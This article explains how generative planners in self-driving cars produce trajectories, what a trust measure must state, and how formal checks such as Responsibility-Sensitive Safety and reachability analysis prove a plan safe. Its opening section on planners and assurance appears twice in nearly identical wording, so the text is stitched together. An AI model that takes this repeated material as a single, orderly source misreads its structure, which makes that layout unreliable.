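# Trust measures and formal guarantees for generative planners in self-driving cars

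## How generative planners drive and what a trust measure must state

A self-driving car turns sensor readings into motion many times a second. Its planner is the software that chooses the motion. The planner outputs a trajectory, which is a timed sequence of future positions, headings and speeds, usually a few seconds long. Engineers used to write planners by hand, using rules and cost functions that penalised hard braking or small gaps. Many developers now train neural networks on examples of driving instead. A generative planner is such a network. It learns a distribution over trajectories and proposes one by sampling from it, much as an image generator samples a picture.

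Generative planners learn a whole distribution because driving rarely has one right answer. Behind a stopped delivery van, some drivers pull out and others wait. A network that reproduced the average of their behavior would creep halfway into the next lane, which none of them did. A network that has learned the distribution can output either pulling out or waiting. But nobody has written down which courses it may output, and an engineer still has to know how far to rely on it before release, as does a regulator issuing a permit or a court hearing a case after a crash. They could use a number measured from driving, or a guarantee, which is a statement proved to hold whenever its listed assumptions hold.

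Planners differ in how much of the car's software they replace. *Foundation Models for Trajectory Planning in Autonomous Driving* (Oksuz, Buburuzan and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers at the supplier Bosch, starts with modular systems, in which a perception module passes explicit results, such as a list of detected cars, to prediction and planning modules. End-to-end systems replace these results with internal numerical representations so that developers can train the whole system together. More recent designs adapt a foundation model, a large network already trained on text or images. A vision-language-action model is an adapted network that takes camera images and text and outputs driving actions, often with written reasoning. Most end-to-end and foundation-model planners learn by imitation, which means that training adjusts the network until its output resembles what a teacher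 driver did.

### One planning cycle

*Learning Direct Control Policies with Flow Matching for Autonomous Driving* (Ceresini, Pirazzoli et al., 2026) describes a planner small enough to follow from end to end. The planner runs 20 times a second in a simulator of the Italian city of Parma. Each cycle begins with a 768-by-768-pixel picture of the scene from above, covering a square 192 metres across with the car at its centre. The picture has four layers: the other road users and their speeds, the drivable surface with its speed limits, the car's route, and the places where it must stop or yield. The simulator fills these layers exactly, whereas perception software in a real car has to fill them from sensor data, with errors. One network compresses the picture, and a second, much smaller network turns the result into 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature values covering the next 3.2 seconds.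 The car executes the first pair, then the cycle starts again with a new picture.

So the car drives only the first of the 64 steps in each plan, then switches to a new plan. Ceresini and colleagues computed the effect on jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. Jerk averaged 0.07 m/s³ within a single plan on familiar roads, but 1.32 m/s³ along the path the car actually drove, about nineteen times as much. Each plan was smooth, but successive plans were inconsistent with one another, which a score computed on single plans would not have shown.

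Larger systems have more steps in each planning cycle. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes an early member of Alpamayo, NVIDIA's family of vision-language-action models. A vision-language model takes in camera images, the car's recent motion and optional text, such as a navigation command, and writes a short explanation linking a driving decision to its causes. An action decoder then produces 64 pairs of accelerations and curvatures, spaced a tenth of a second apart. A simple equation of vehicle motion converts these to positions. At each step, speed changes by acceleration times the time step, and heading changes by curvature times distance travelled. NVIDIA's researchers chose accelerations and curvatures because training on raw positions picked up sensor noise. This choice also means that every output obeys the motion equation, though it may be wrong in other ways. In many systems, a separate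 controller then converts the trajectory into steering and accelerator commands.

### Denoising, flows and tokens

A diffusion planner makes a trajectory by removing noise. Winter, Vivekanandan and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI for Autonomous Driving*, describe the two halves of the method. In training, a program adds random noise to a real example, a little at a time, until only noise is left, and the network learns to reverse the process. In the usual formulation the example after k rounds of noise is

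x_k = √ᾱ_k · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_k) · ε,

where x₀ is the recorded trajectory, ε is Gaussian noise and ᾱ_k falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as k grows. The network receives x_k, the step number and the scene, and learns to predict ε. On the road the computer starts from pure noise and removes a part of the predicted noise at each pass, until a trajectory remains.

Flow matching has the same start and finish but a straighter road between them. Training mixes a recorded control sequence z with noise in proportion t, so that x_t = t·z + (1 − t)·ε, and the network learns the velocity that carries noise to data. Its target is simply z − ε. Ceresini and colleagues train their planner this way, and *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) gives the same target for Alpamayo. To produce a plan, the computer draws a starting point and takes small steps along the learned velocity field u:

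X_{t+h} = X_t + h · u(X_t, t).

Suppose every recorded driver in a scene braked at −2 m/s² and the random start is +0.5. The velocity is −2 − 0.5 = −2.5, so ten steps of size 0.1 take the sample from +0.5 to −2.

Ambiguous scenes are harder because the network is trained with a squared-error loss, so at each point it learns the average of the velocities that the training examples would give there. If half the drivers in those examples passed an obstacle on the left (+1) and half on the right (−1), a run that starts from positive noise ends at +1 and one that starts from negative noise ends at −1. A run that starts at exactly zero stays there because the two directions cancel, and the planned path goes straight into the obstacle. Ceresini and colleagues start every run from zero so that the same scene always gives the same plan. Real scenes are seldom so symmetric, and nothing in their results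 points to this failure, but the example shows that a repeatable planner is not necessarily safer.

The number of integration steps also matters. When Ceresini and colleagues cut it from ten to one, the share of urban test episodes that ended in a collision rose from 3.75% to 9.25%. Although the network's weights were the same in both cases, the two settings should be measured as separate planners.

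An autoregressive planner generates a trajectory one token at a time, as a chatbot generates text. In the token version of Alpamayo-R1, a program rounds each acceleration and curvature to one of a set of equally spaced values, each with its own token. The network outputs a probability for every possible next token, given the scene and all tokens so far. The program draws one, appends it and repeats, so a trajectory of 64 acceleration-curvature pairs takes about 128 draws. NVIDIA's researchers measured 222 milliseconds for decoding a trajectory this way and 8.75 milliseconds with flow matching. They kept the tokens for training but moved the final output to the flow decoder. *WAM-Flow* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) keeps discrete tokens but fills them in together over a few passes. Its planner scored 88.7 with one pass and 90.3 with five on the driving benchmark NAVSIM.

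### Choosing among candidates

A sampler can generate as many candidate trajectories as computing time allows, but the car can follow only one. A ranking program may score the candidates for collisions, progress and comfort, or a second network may score them. The planner may also skip ranking and use the first sample as the plan. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) notes that Alpamayo 1 generates a single trajectory by default, though the number can be changed.

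Some well-known scores measure only the best of several sampled plans. NVIDIA reports a minADE_6 of 0.911 metres for its latest model, Alpamayo 2 Super, on 1,434 difficult recorded scenes. For a metric of this type, the evaluator draws six trajectories, measures the average distance of each from what the human driver did, and keeps the smallest. On the road, the car has no recording to choose by, so the score doesn't show how far off the plan the car executes would be.

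At an industry summit in September 2026, NVIDIA product director Matt Cragun presented an onboard design in which a classical software stack and a reasoning stack each generate a trajectory, and an arbitration layer evaluates them and picks one in real time, according to Nikkei Business' *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026). At the same event, Yuji Fujita of PwC Consulting called such hybrids, which use rules for the safety constraints and a learned model to judge the situation, the mainstream of current development. A safety filter is a component that accepts, corrects or replaces a plan to meet a safety condition, and what one can prove about it depends on what it checks.

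### What developers have disclosed

The robotaxi company Waymo has confirmed the outline of its planner but little of the detail. According to *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025), one encoder fuses camera, lidar and radar data for fast reactions, a vision-language model handles rare and complicated scenes, and a "World Decoder" generates the trajectories. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) calls this component a "generative world decoder". A separate onboard layer then verifies the trajectories. According to *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (Waymo, 2026), this layer is itself "AI-based" and checks each proposal against physical limits and traffic law. Neither Waymo post specifies whether the decoder uses diffusion, flow matching or tokens, how many candidates it produces, or how often the layer rejects one. The rejection rate would be especially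 useful, because a check that depends on learned components needs evidence that it works.

NVIDIA has disclosed far more about its model, but no car will run that model as released. The model card, *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026), describes a 32-billion-parameter language and vision backbone with a 2.3-billion-parameter diffusion decoder. NVIDIA has also published the weights and the inference code. The measured configuration used ten diffusion steps and about 72 gigabytes of memory on a data-centre processor. Nikkei Business reports that, for use in the vehicle, developers are to distil the model into one of roughly 2 billion parameters by training the small network to copy the large one. Any measurement made on the large model has to be repeated on the small one. The card also calls for further testing on data from the intended use before deployment.

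Wayve, a London company that sells driving software to carmakers, describes its product as a single end-to-end model. Wayve says the system runs on the car's own computer without "deterministic, map-based systems", according to The Robot Report. Commercial robotaxi trials with Uber are due from 2026, according to OTPP, one of Wayve's investors. Tesla has also moved to an end-to-end model, according to Shirouzu's news report on Wayve. These sources don't establish whether either company's production planner samples from a distribution. The Japanese start-up Turing has also shown a single network that goes from seven cameras to control, but that account gives no sampling method. The term "end-to-end" describes how the parts connect, so a regulator can't tell from it whether two runs on the same scene would give the same plan.

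### Why older assurance methods fit badly

Conventional safety engineering starts from a written requirement, such as "brake when the time to collision falls below two seconds". An engineer traces the requirement to the code that implements it and tests that code around that threshold. A trained planner has no such code. The nearest thing to its specification is its training data, which can contain habits that nobody asked for. Ceresini and colleagues trained a planner on demonstrations from a rule-based driver that sometimes cut corners, partly because of its steering method, and the planner learned to cut corners too.

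A generative planner may also produce different trajectories for the same scene. NVIDIA's sample code for Alpamayo 2 Super draws reasoning and trajectory at random, with a temperature setting that controls how much the draws vary. Passing a test once therefore shows only that one draw was acceptable. *VLADriveBench* (2026) reports that Alpamayo produces identical trajectories when the random seed is fixed. Fixing the seed helps engineers debug the planner and reconstruct crashes, but it doesn't show that the planner will drive acceptably in new scenes, which differ from every scene in the test.

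Even the Parma planner's simplified input picture holds about 2.4 million numbers, so no test programme can cover every scene the planner might meet next. A small change in the input may also change the plan, as the jerk figures suggest.

Lastly, a planner can produce a wrong trajectory that looks right. A smooth curve past a parked car looks plausible whether or not a child is standing behind the car. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo vice president Srikanth Thirumalai says that "even the best AI models with trillions of parameters still hallucinate." He was arguing against competitors who rely on a single end-to-end model, so he has an interest in the claim. But Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, an independent account, makes the same point about vision-language models, which may overlook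 objects or report ones that are not there.

Testing has had to move from judging single outputs to judging driving, which can be done open-loop or closed-loop. In open-loop testing, an evaluator compares the planner's plans with a recording, so the traffic doesn't react if the planner changes lane. In closed-loop testing, the planner drives in simulation or on a road, and its actions affect what happens next. Closed-loop testing is very important for planners that learn by imitation. Winter and colleagues explain that a small error takes the car into a situation slightly unlike the training data, where the next error tends to be larger, so the errors compound.

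That is one form of distribution shift, a difference between the situations a model was trained or calibrated on and those it is now used in. New roads are another. Ceresini and colleagues trained on city streets at an average of 6.4 metres per second (23 km/h) and tested on held-out urban areas and on highways at up to 90 km/h. The collision rate fell from 3.75% to 2.75%. They interpret this as good generalisation, but concede that highways present fewer difficult encounters and that the car held its lane less precisely at speed. I think these caveats matter more than the lower collision rate, because a planner can drive worse and still collide less often on an easier test.

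## How generative planners drive and what a trust measure must state

A self-driving car has to turn sensor readings into motion many times a second. The planner is the software that chooses the motion. It outputs a trajectory, which is a timed sequence of future positions, headings and speeds, usually a few seconds long. Engineers used to write planners by hand, using rules and cost functions that penalised hard braking or small gaps. Many developers now train neural networks on examples of driving instead. A generative planner is a neural network that learns a distribution over trajectories from such examples and proposes a trajectory by sampling from it, much as an image generator samples a picture.

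Generative planners learn a whole distribution because driving rarely has one right answer. Behind a stopped delivery van, some drivers pull out and others wait. A network that reproduced the average of their behavior would creep halfway into the next lane, which none of them did. One that has learned the distribution can output either course. But nobody has written down which courses it may output, and the engineer who releases it, the regulator who issues the permit and the court that hears the case after a crash all need to know how far to rely on it. They could use a number measured from driving or a guarantee, which is a statement proved to hold whenever its listed assumptions hold.

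Planners differ in how much of the car's software they replace. *Foundation Models for Trajectory Planning in Autonomous Driving* (Oksuz, Buburuzan and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers at the supplier Bosch, starts with modular systems, in which a perception module passes explicit results, such as a list of detected cars, to prediction and planning modules. End-to-end systems replace these results with internal numerical representations, so developers can train the whole system together. More recent designs adapt a foundation model, a large network already trained on text or images. A vision-language-action model is an adapted network that takes camera images and text and outputs driving actions, often with written reasoning. Most end-to-end and foundation-model planners learn by imitation, which means that training adjusts the network until its output resembles what a teacher driver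 did.

### One planning cycle

*Learning Direct Control Policies with Flow Matching for Autonomous Driving* (Ceresini, Pirazzoli and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that runs 20 times a second in a simulator of the Italian city of Parma. Each cycle begins with a 768-by-768-pixel picture of the scene from above, covering a square 192 metres across with the car at its centre. The picture has four layers: the other road users and their speeds, the drivable surface with its speed limits, the car's route, and the places where it must stop or yield. The simulator fills these layers exactly, but in a real car, perception software has to fill them from sensor data, with errors. One network compresses the picture, and a second, much smaller network turns the result into 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature values covering the next 3.2 seconds. The car executes only the first pair, then the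 cycle repeats with an updated picture.

So the car discards 63 of every 64 steps it plans, and the path it drives is made up of the first steps of many different plans. Ceresini and colleagues found that jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, averaged 0.07 m/s³ within a single plan on familiar kinds of road. Along the path the car actually drove, it averaged 1.32 m/s³, about nineteen times as much. Each plan was smooth, but successive plans were inconsistent with one another, which a score computed on single plans would not have shown.

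Larger systems have a longer cycle. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes an early model in Alpamayo, NVIDIA's family of vision-language-action models. A vision-language model takes in camera images, the car's recent motion and optional text, such as a navigation command, and writes a short explanation linking a driving decision to its causes. An action decoder then produces 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature values, spaced a tenth of a second apart. A simple equation of vehicle motion converts these to positions. At each step, speed changes by acceleration times the time step, and heading changes by curvature times distance travelled. NVIDIA's researchers chose this method because training on raw positions picked up sensor noise. It also ensures that every output obeys the motion equation, though the output may be wrong in other ways. In many systems, a separate controller then converts the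 trajectory into steering and accelerator commands.

### Denoising, flows and tokens

A diffusion planner makes a trajectory by removing noise. Winter, Vivekanandan and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI for Autonomous Driving*, describe the two halves of the method. In training, a program adds random noise to a real example, a little at a time, until only noise is left, and the network learns to reverse the process. In the usual formulation the example after k rounds of noise is

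x_k = √ᾱ_k · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_k) · ε,

where x₀ is the recorded trajectory, ε is Gaussian noise and ᾱ_k falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as k grows. The network receives x_k, the step number and the scene, and learns to predict ε. On the road the computer starts from pure noise and removes part of the predicted noise at each pass, until a trajectory remains.

Flow matching has the same start and finish but a straighter path between them. Training mixes a recorded control sequence z with noise in proportion t, so that x_t = t·z + (1 − t)·ε, and the network learns the velocity that carries noise to data. Its target is simply z − ε. Ceresini and colleagues train their planner this way, and *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) gives the same target for Alpamayo. To produce a plan, the computer picks a starting point and takes small steps along the learned velocity field u:

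X_{t+h} = X_t + h · u(X_t, t).

Suppose every recorded driver in a scene braked at −2 m/s² and the random start is +0.5. The velocity that moves the sample is then −2 − 0.5 = −2.5, so ten steps of size 0.1 take it from +0.5 to −2.

Ambiguous scenes are harder. The training loss is a squared error, so at each point the network learns the average of the velocities that the examples would give there. Suppose half the drivers passed an obstacle on the left (+1) and half on the right (−1). A positive start ends at +1 and a negative start at −1, so the noise determines the side. A start at exactly zero stays there because the two directions cancel, and the car drives straight into the obstacle. Ceresini and colleagues start every run from zero so that the same scene always gives the same plan. Real scenes are seldom so symmetric, and nothing in their results points to this failure, but the example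 shows that making a planner repeatable does not guarantee that it is safer.

The number of integration steps also matters. When Ceresini and colleagues cut it from ten to one, using the same network weights, the share of urban test episodes that ended in a collision rose from 3.75% to 9.25%. A trust measure should therefore treat the two configurations as different planners.

An autoregressive planner generates a trajectory as a chatbot generates text, one token at a time. In the token version of Alpamayo-R1, a program rounds each acceleration and curvature to one of a set of equally spaced values, each with its own token. The network outputs a probability for every possible next token, given the scene and all tokens so far; the program draws one, appends it and repeats. A trajectory of 64 acceleration-curvature pairs takes about 128 draws in sequence, which is slow. *Alpamayo-R1* reports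 222 milliseconds for decoding a trajectory token by token, against 8.75 milliseconds by flow matching. The model keeps the tokens for training but uses the flow decoder for its final output. *WAM-Flow* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) keeps discrete tokens but fills them in together over a few passes. Its planner scored 88.7 on the driving benchmark NAVSIM with one pass and 90.3 with five.

### Choosing among candidates

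A sampler can generate as many candidate trajectories as computing time allows, but the car can follow only one. A ranking program may score the candidates for collisions, progress and comfort, or a second network may score them. If there is no ranking, the first sample becomes the plan. Alpamayo 1 generates a single trajectory by default, though the number can be changed, according to *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026).

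NVIDIA reports a minADE_6 of 0.911 metres for its latest model, Alpamayo 2 Super, on 1,434 difficult recorded samples. For a metric of this type, the evaluator draws six trajectories, measures the average distance of each from the human driver's, and keeps the smallest. On the road there is no recording to identify the closest trajectory, so the score doesn't measure how far off the executed one would be.

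Nikkei Business' *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026) reports that NVIDIA product director Matt Cragun presented an in-car design with a selection stage at an industry summit in September 2026. A classical software stack and a reasoning stack each generate a trajectory, and an arbitration layer evaluates them and picks one in real time. At the same event, a PwC consultant described hybrids, which use rules for the safety constraints and a learned model to judge the situation, as the mainstream of current development. A safety filter is a component that accepts, corrects or replaces a plan to meet a safety condition.

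### What developers have disclosed

Waymo, the robotaxi company with more than 200 million driverless miles, has confirmed the outline of its planner but few details. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one encoder that fuses camera, lidar and radar data for fast reactions, a vision-language model that handles rare and complicated scenes, and a "World Decoder" that generates the trajectories. Tsui's *ML at Waymo* (2026) calls that component a "generative world decoder". A separate onboard layer then verifies the trajectories. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that this layer is itself "AI-based" and checks each proposal against physical limits and traffic laws. Neither Waymo post specifies whether the decoder uses diffusion, flow matching or tokens, how many candidates it produces, or how often the layer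 rejects one. The rejection rate would be especially useful, since a check that depends on learned components needs evidence of its own.

NVIDIA has disclosed far more, but about a model that is too large for the car. The model card, *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026), describes a 32-billion-parameter vision-language backbone with a 2.3-billion-parameter diffusion decoder, and NVIDIA has published the weights and inference code. NVIDIA measured a configuration that used ten diffusion steps and more than 70 gigabytes of memory on a data-centre processor. Nikkei Business reports that the plan for the vehicle is to distil this model into one of roughly 2 billion parameters by training a small network to copy the large one. Developers will have to repeat any measurements of the large model on the small one. According to the card, the model needs further testing on data from the intended use before deployment.

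Wayve, a London company that sells driving software to carmakers, describes its product as end-to-end AI. According to The Robot Report, the company says the system runs on the car's own computer and does not rely on deterministic, map-based systems. The pension fund OTPP gives 2026 as the start date for Wayve's commercial robotaxi trials with Uber. Tesla has also moved to an end-to-end model, according to Shirouzu's news report on Wayve, and the Japanese firm Turing has demonstrated a single network that goes from seven cameras to vehicle control. These descriptions do not establish whether the companies' planners sample from a distribution. "End-to-end" describes how the parts connect, so a regulator cannot infer from it whether two runs on the same scene would give the same plan.

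### Why older assurance methods fit badly

Conventional safety engineering starts from a written requirement, such as "brake when the time to collision falls below two seconds". An engineer traces the requirement to the code that implements it and tests that code at the two-second boundary. A trained planner has no such code. The nearest thing to its specification is its training data, which can contain unintended habits. Ceresini and colleagues trained a planner on demonstrations from a rule-based driver that sometimes cut corners, partly because of its steering method, and the planner learned to cut corners too.

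A generative planner can also produce different outputs for the same scene. NVIDIA's sample code for Alpamayo 2 Super samples its output at random, with a temperature setting that controls how far the samples stray from the most likely tokens. Passing a test once therefore shows only that one sample was acceptable. Engineers can make the output repeatable by fixing the random seed, and the experiments in *VLADriveBench* (2026) produced identical trajectories from Alpamayo that way. A fixed seed helps with debugging and reconstructing a crash, but it doesn't show that the planner will drive acceptably in a new scene, which will differ from every scene in the test.

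Even the Parma planner's simplified input picture holds about 2.4 million numbers, so no test programme can try every scene the planner might meet next. Judging by the jerk figures, a small change in the input may also change the plan.

A planner's output can also look right when it is wrong. For example, a smooth curve past a parked car is plausible whether or not a child stands behind the car. "Even the best AI models with trillions of parameters still hallucinate," Waymo's vice president Srikanth Thirumalai said in an interview for Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). He was arguing against competitors who rely on a single end-to-end model, so his view may be biased. But Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, an independent account, makes the same point about foundation models, which may overlook objects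 or report ones that are not there.

For these reasons, developers test the driving as well as the plans. In open-loop testing, an evaluator compares plans with a recording, so the traffic does not react if the planner changes lane. In closed-loop testing, the planner drives, in simulation or on a road, and its actions affect what happens next. Closed-loop testing is indispensable for planners that learn by imitation. Winter and colleagues explain that the situations in use can differ from those in training, and that errors then compound, because a small mistake takes the car somewhere slightly unlike the training data, where the next mistake tends to be larger.

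That is one form of distribution shift, a difference between the situations in a model's training or calibration data and those it now meets. New roads are another. Ceresini and colleagues trained on city streets at an average of 6.4 metres per second (23 km/h) and tested on unseen urban areas and on highways at up to 90 km/h. The collision rate fell from 3.75% to 2.75%. They interpret this as good generalisation, but concede that highways present fewer difficult encounters and that the car held its lane less precisely at speed. These caveats probably deserve more weight than the lower collision rate, because a planner can drive worse and still collide less often on an easier test.

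### The four parts of a trust measure

A trust measure is a number about a planner, reported with the event it counts, the population of drives it covers, the unit of time or distance, and the uncertainty. The population should match the operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions the developer intends the system for.

Even when everyone agrees on what counts as a failure, the meaning of "99% safe" depends on whether the figure is per trip, per mile or per plan. If it is per trip, one trip in a hundred contains a failure. If it is per mile, a ten-mile trip has about a 90% chance of passing without a failure, and a fleet that covers 200 million miles should expect about two million failures. If it is per plan, a planner that produces ten plans a second produces 600 a minute. If the plans were independent, the chance of a minute without a failure would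 be 0.99⁶⁰⁰, or about 0.24%.

Real plans are not independent. Two plans made a tenth of a second apart come from the same network and almost the same scene, so if the perception software misses a cyclist in one, it will probably miss the cyclist in the next. Failures therefore come in runs. With the failure rate fixed at 1% of plans, nearly nine minutes in ten are free of failure if the bad plans come in runs of 50, and 99% are if all 600 plans in a minute succeed or fail together. Runs can still be more dangerous than isolated failures, because the car replaces an isolated bad plan within a tenth of a second but will drive five seconds of consistently bad ones.

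The uncertainty in a success rate depends on how many drives it was measured over. One failure in 100 drives and 1,000 failures in 100,000 both give a 99% success rate. If the drives are independent, the 95% interval for the failure rate runs from about 0.03% to 5.4% with 100 drives and from 0.94% to 1.06% with 100,000. Small differences between models are also uncertain. In NVIDIA's closed-loop simulator, Alpamayo 2 Super scored 1.50 ± 0.13 and its smaller predecessor scored 1.37 ± 0.10. The ranges overlap, so part or all of the lead could be due to chance.

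The Parma paper is careful but still omits information a reader would need to reuse its collision rates. The event is any collision of the car with another road user or an obstacle. Ceresini and colleagues attribute most of the collisions to aggressive simulated drivers, some of whom hit the car from behind, so the rate does not measure planner error. The population is 40 urban locations with ten fixed starts each, in a simulator without sensor noise. The unit is an episode, which has no fixed length in miles. The paper gives no confidence interval for the 3.75% urban rate; treating the 400 episodes as independent gives a range of about 2% to 6%. For unfamiliar roads, it describes 100 episodes but reports a rate of 2.75%, which no whole number of collisions out of 100 can produce. The rate may be an average over several runs, but the paper does not specify this.

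### Trustworthiness and feelings of trust

A planner is trustworthy to the extent that it performs as its developer claims in the stated conditions. How safe passengers feel, which none of these numbers measures, can change while that performance stays the same. Vision-language-action models make the two easy to confuse because, as Oksuz and colleagues observe, a model that can explain its behaviour in words can reassure users. That reassurance is evidence of safety only if the explanation matches what produced the trajectory.

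*Generative AI for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the whole field, treats public acceptance, including the vandalism of Waymo cars, as a separate problem from technical reliability and concentrates on the technical side. It lists evaluation and safety checks among the main obstacles, and theoretical assurances and trust metrics as topics for future research. It describes dependable real-time performance over millions of miles and diverse conditions as crucial and still hard to guarantee. That is about the most demanding guarantee one could ask for, and a proof about a single finished plan, under listed limits on how other road users can move, has to establish much less.

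## Proofs that a finished plan is safe

A separate program can check a finished trajectory without any knowledge of the network that produced it. The trajectory specifies where the car will be at each moment, and the program compares those positions with the places that other road users could occupy. This suits generative planners well because their output varies from draw to draw, and the same guarantee holds whichever trajectory the planner draws, as long as the program checks it before the car follows it. The guarantee depends on assumptions about how hard other cars can brake, how quickly a pedestrian can move and what the sensors have detected, and most of the disagreement about these proofs concerns those assumptions.

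### The gap a following car must keep

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of driving rules precise enough to use in proofs. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance technology, proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They first show that a car surrounded by others on a busy motorway cannot ensure that none of them hits it. Since no planner can guarantee that its car will never be in a collision, they aim for a car that never causes one. They base RSS on the duty of care in tort law, which obliges people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others, and reduce this duty to five rules. A driver must not hit anyone from behind, cut in recklessly or insist on right of way, must be careful where visibility is limited, and must avoid any accident that can be avoided without causing another.

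The first rule becomes a formula. Suppose the car in front brakes at up to a_max,brake. The car behind takes a response time ρ to react, during which it may still be accelerating at up to a_max,accel, and then brakes at a_min,brake or harder. If the rear car is travelling at v_r and the front car at v_f, the gap between them must be at least

d_min = v_r·ρ + ½·a_max,accel·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a_max,accel)² / (2·a_min,brake) − v_f² / (2·a_max,brake),

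or zero if this comes out negative. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the distance in which the front car stops.

In this example, two cars travel at 15 m/s (54 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 seconds and a maximum acceleration of 3 m/s². The rear car brakes at 4 m/s² or more, and the front car at 8 m/s² or less. The required gap is 7.5 + 0.375 + 34.03 − 14.06 = 27.8 metres. The table changes one assumption at a time.

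| Assumption changed | Required gap |
|---|---|
| None | 27.8 m |
| Response time of 1 second | 42.9 m |
| No acceleration during the response time | 21.6 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or harder | 16.5 m |
| Front car brakes at no more than 6 m/s² | 23.2 m |
| Front car can stop instantly | 41.9 m |

The two-second rule leaves 30 metres at this speed, which is enough in the original case but far too little if the response takes a full second. Wrong assumptions can also cause a crash. If the rear car keeps exactly 27.8 metres but can brake at only 3 m/s² on a wet road, it hits the stopped car in front at about 30 km/h.

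Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use induction to extend the formula from one moment to a whole drive. Two cars cannot touch unless the gap between them first becomes unsafe. When that happens, the rear car must make what they call the proper response, which lets it accelerate within the limit until ρ has passed and then requires it to brake at a_min,brake or harder. By the definition of d_min, this keeps the cars apart until the gap is safe again or the rear car has stopped. A stopped car may not set off until the gap is safe. Either way, the cars are back in a safe situation, and the same argument applies the next time the gap becomes unsafe. Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* gives a simpler version for the public, in which the car brakes as soon as the gap falls below d_min.

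When many cars are nearby, the program calculates an acceleration limit for each one and stays within the lowest. This works only because RSS never requires a driver to speed up for a car approaching from behind. If it did, it could require speeding up for one car and braking for another, and the program would have to consider all the cars together.

The proof fails if the front car brakes harder than a_max,brake, and the car behind can't determine how hard the front car can brake. Setting the limit very high makes the assumption safer but the driving worse. At the extreme, the car must treat every moving vehicle ahead as if it were standing still, which would block normal traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set the values. IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard, specifies the assumptions about other road users' foreseeable behaviour that a safety model has to consider.

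Even a short proof can contain a mistake. *Minimum safe distance* (Braun, 2018) corrects a small error that Thusitha Parakrama found in the original derivation of the RSS distance. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a machine-checked proof, written in the theorem prover KeYmaera X, that cars following the RSS rules along a lane do not collide. It also translates the formal model into Python code in a way that preserves the proof, so engineers can run the code in simulation and see where the simulated cars depart from the model.

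### Everywhere another road user could be

A distance formula works for cars in a lane, but a planner must also handle junctions, cyclists and pedestrians. Set-based verification handles these with reachable sets, which contain every position a vehicle or pedestrian could occupy at a given time under stated limits on its motion. Althoff and Dolan (2014) tested this method on an automated car at Carnegie Mellon University in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*. Their guarantee holds only for the behaviours and uncertainties in the model, and all later guarantees of this kind have the same limit.

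Pek, Koschi and Althoff, in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, set out the check in full. For each road user, a program starts from the measured position and speed, with their possible errors, and computes the area that the road user could cover at each future time t. Call the union of these areas O_B(t). The program also computes O_ego(t), the area the car itself could cover while following the plan, allowing for sensor noise and imperfect steering. The plan is free of collisions up to time t_h if

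O_ego(t) ∩ O_B(t) = ∅ for every t between 0 and t_h.

If no area overlaps at any time, no permitted motion of the other road users can lead to a collision.

Four limits keep the areas from covering the whole road: each road user has a maximum acceleration, and vehicles do not reverse in their lane, accelerate beyond a chosen top speed, or move into a lane for oncoming traffic. If the program detects a driver breaking one of these limits, it drops that limit for that driver and enlarges the area. Because it can do this only after the driver has begun to break the limit, the earlier area may have been too small.

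The assumed acceleration limits deserve as much scrutiny as the theorem. In their two test scenarios, Pek and colleagues assume that vehicles accelerate at up to 8 m/s² and pedestrians at up to 0.6 m/s². The vehicle limit is generous, but the pedestrian limit is too low, because a child who breaks into a run accelerates much faster and would leave the area the program had marked out.

The areas also grow quickly. A car travelling at 20 m/s, with acceleration and braking limited to 8 m/s², could be 16 to 24 metres further on after one second and 24 to 56 metres further on after two. A checker that applied this test to a whole plan several seconds long would reject most plans in traffic.

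### A fallback for every cycle

In *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, Pek and Althoff avoid this by checking only the first part of the intended trajectory. The program then attaches a fail-safe trajectory, an emergency manoeuvre that brakes or swerves clear of every reachable set. The car may drive the first part only after the program has found this manoeuvre. The manoeuvre begins at the last point on the intended trajectory from which the program can still guarantee an escape.

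An emergency manoeuvre that avoids collisions for five seconds could still leave the car unable to avoid one in the sixth. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) describes earlier guarantees as covering the next one or two seconds. Pek and Althoff remove the time limit by requiring each fail-safe trajectory to end in an invariably safe state, from which the car can avoid collisions indefinitely. Finding all such states would take too long, so their program uses a smaller set that it can compute quickly. The set contains states in which the car is far enough from the vehicle ahead either to brake in time or to swerve into the next lane.

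A car can often avoid an obstacle by swerving when it is too late to brake. The test car could brake at up to 4 m/s² and accelerate sideways at up to 8 m/s², and its brakes and steering each took up to 0.3 seconds to react. At 15 m/s, it needs about 33 metres to stop before a stationary obstacle, but only about 19 metres to move 3.5 metres sideways into a free lane.

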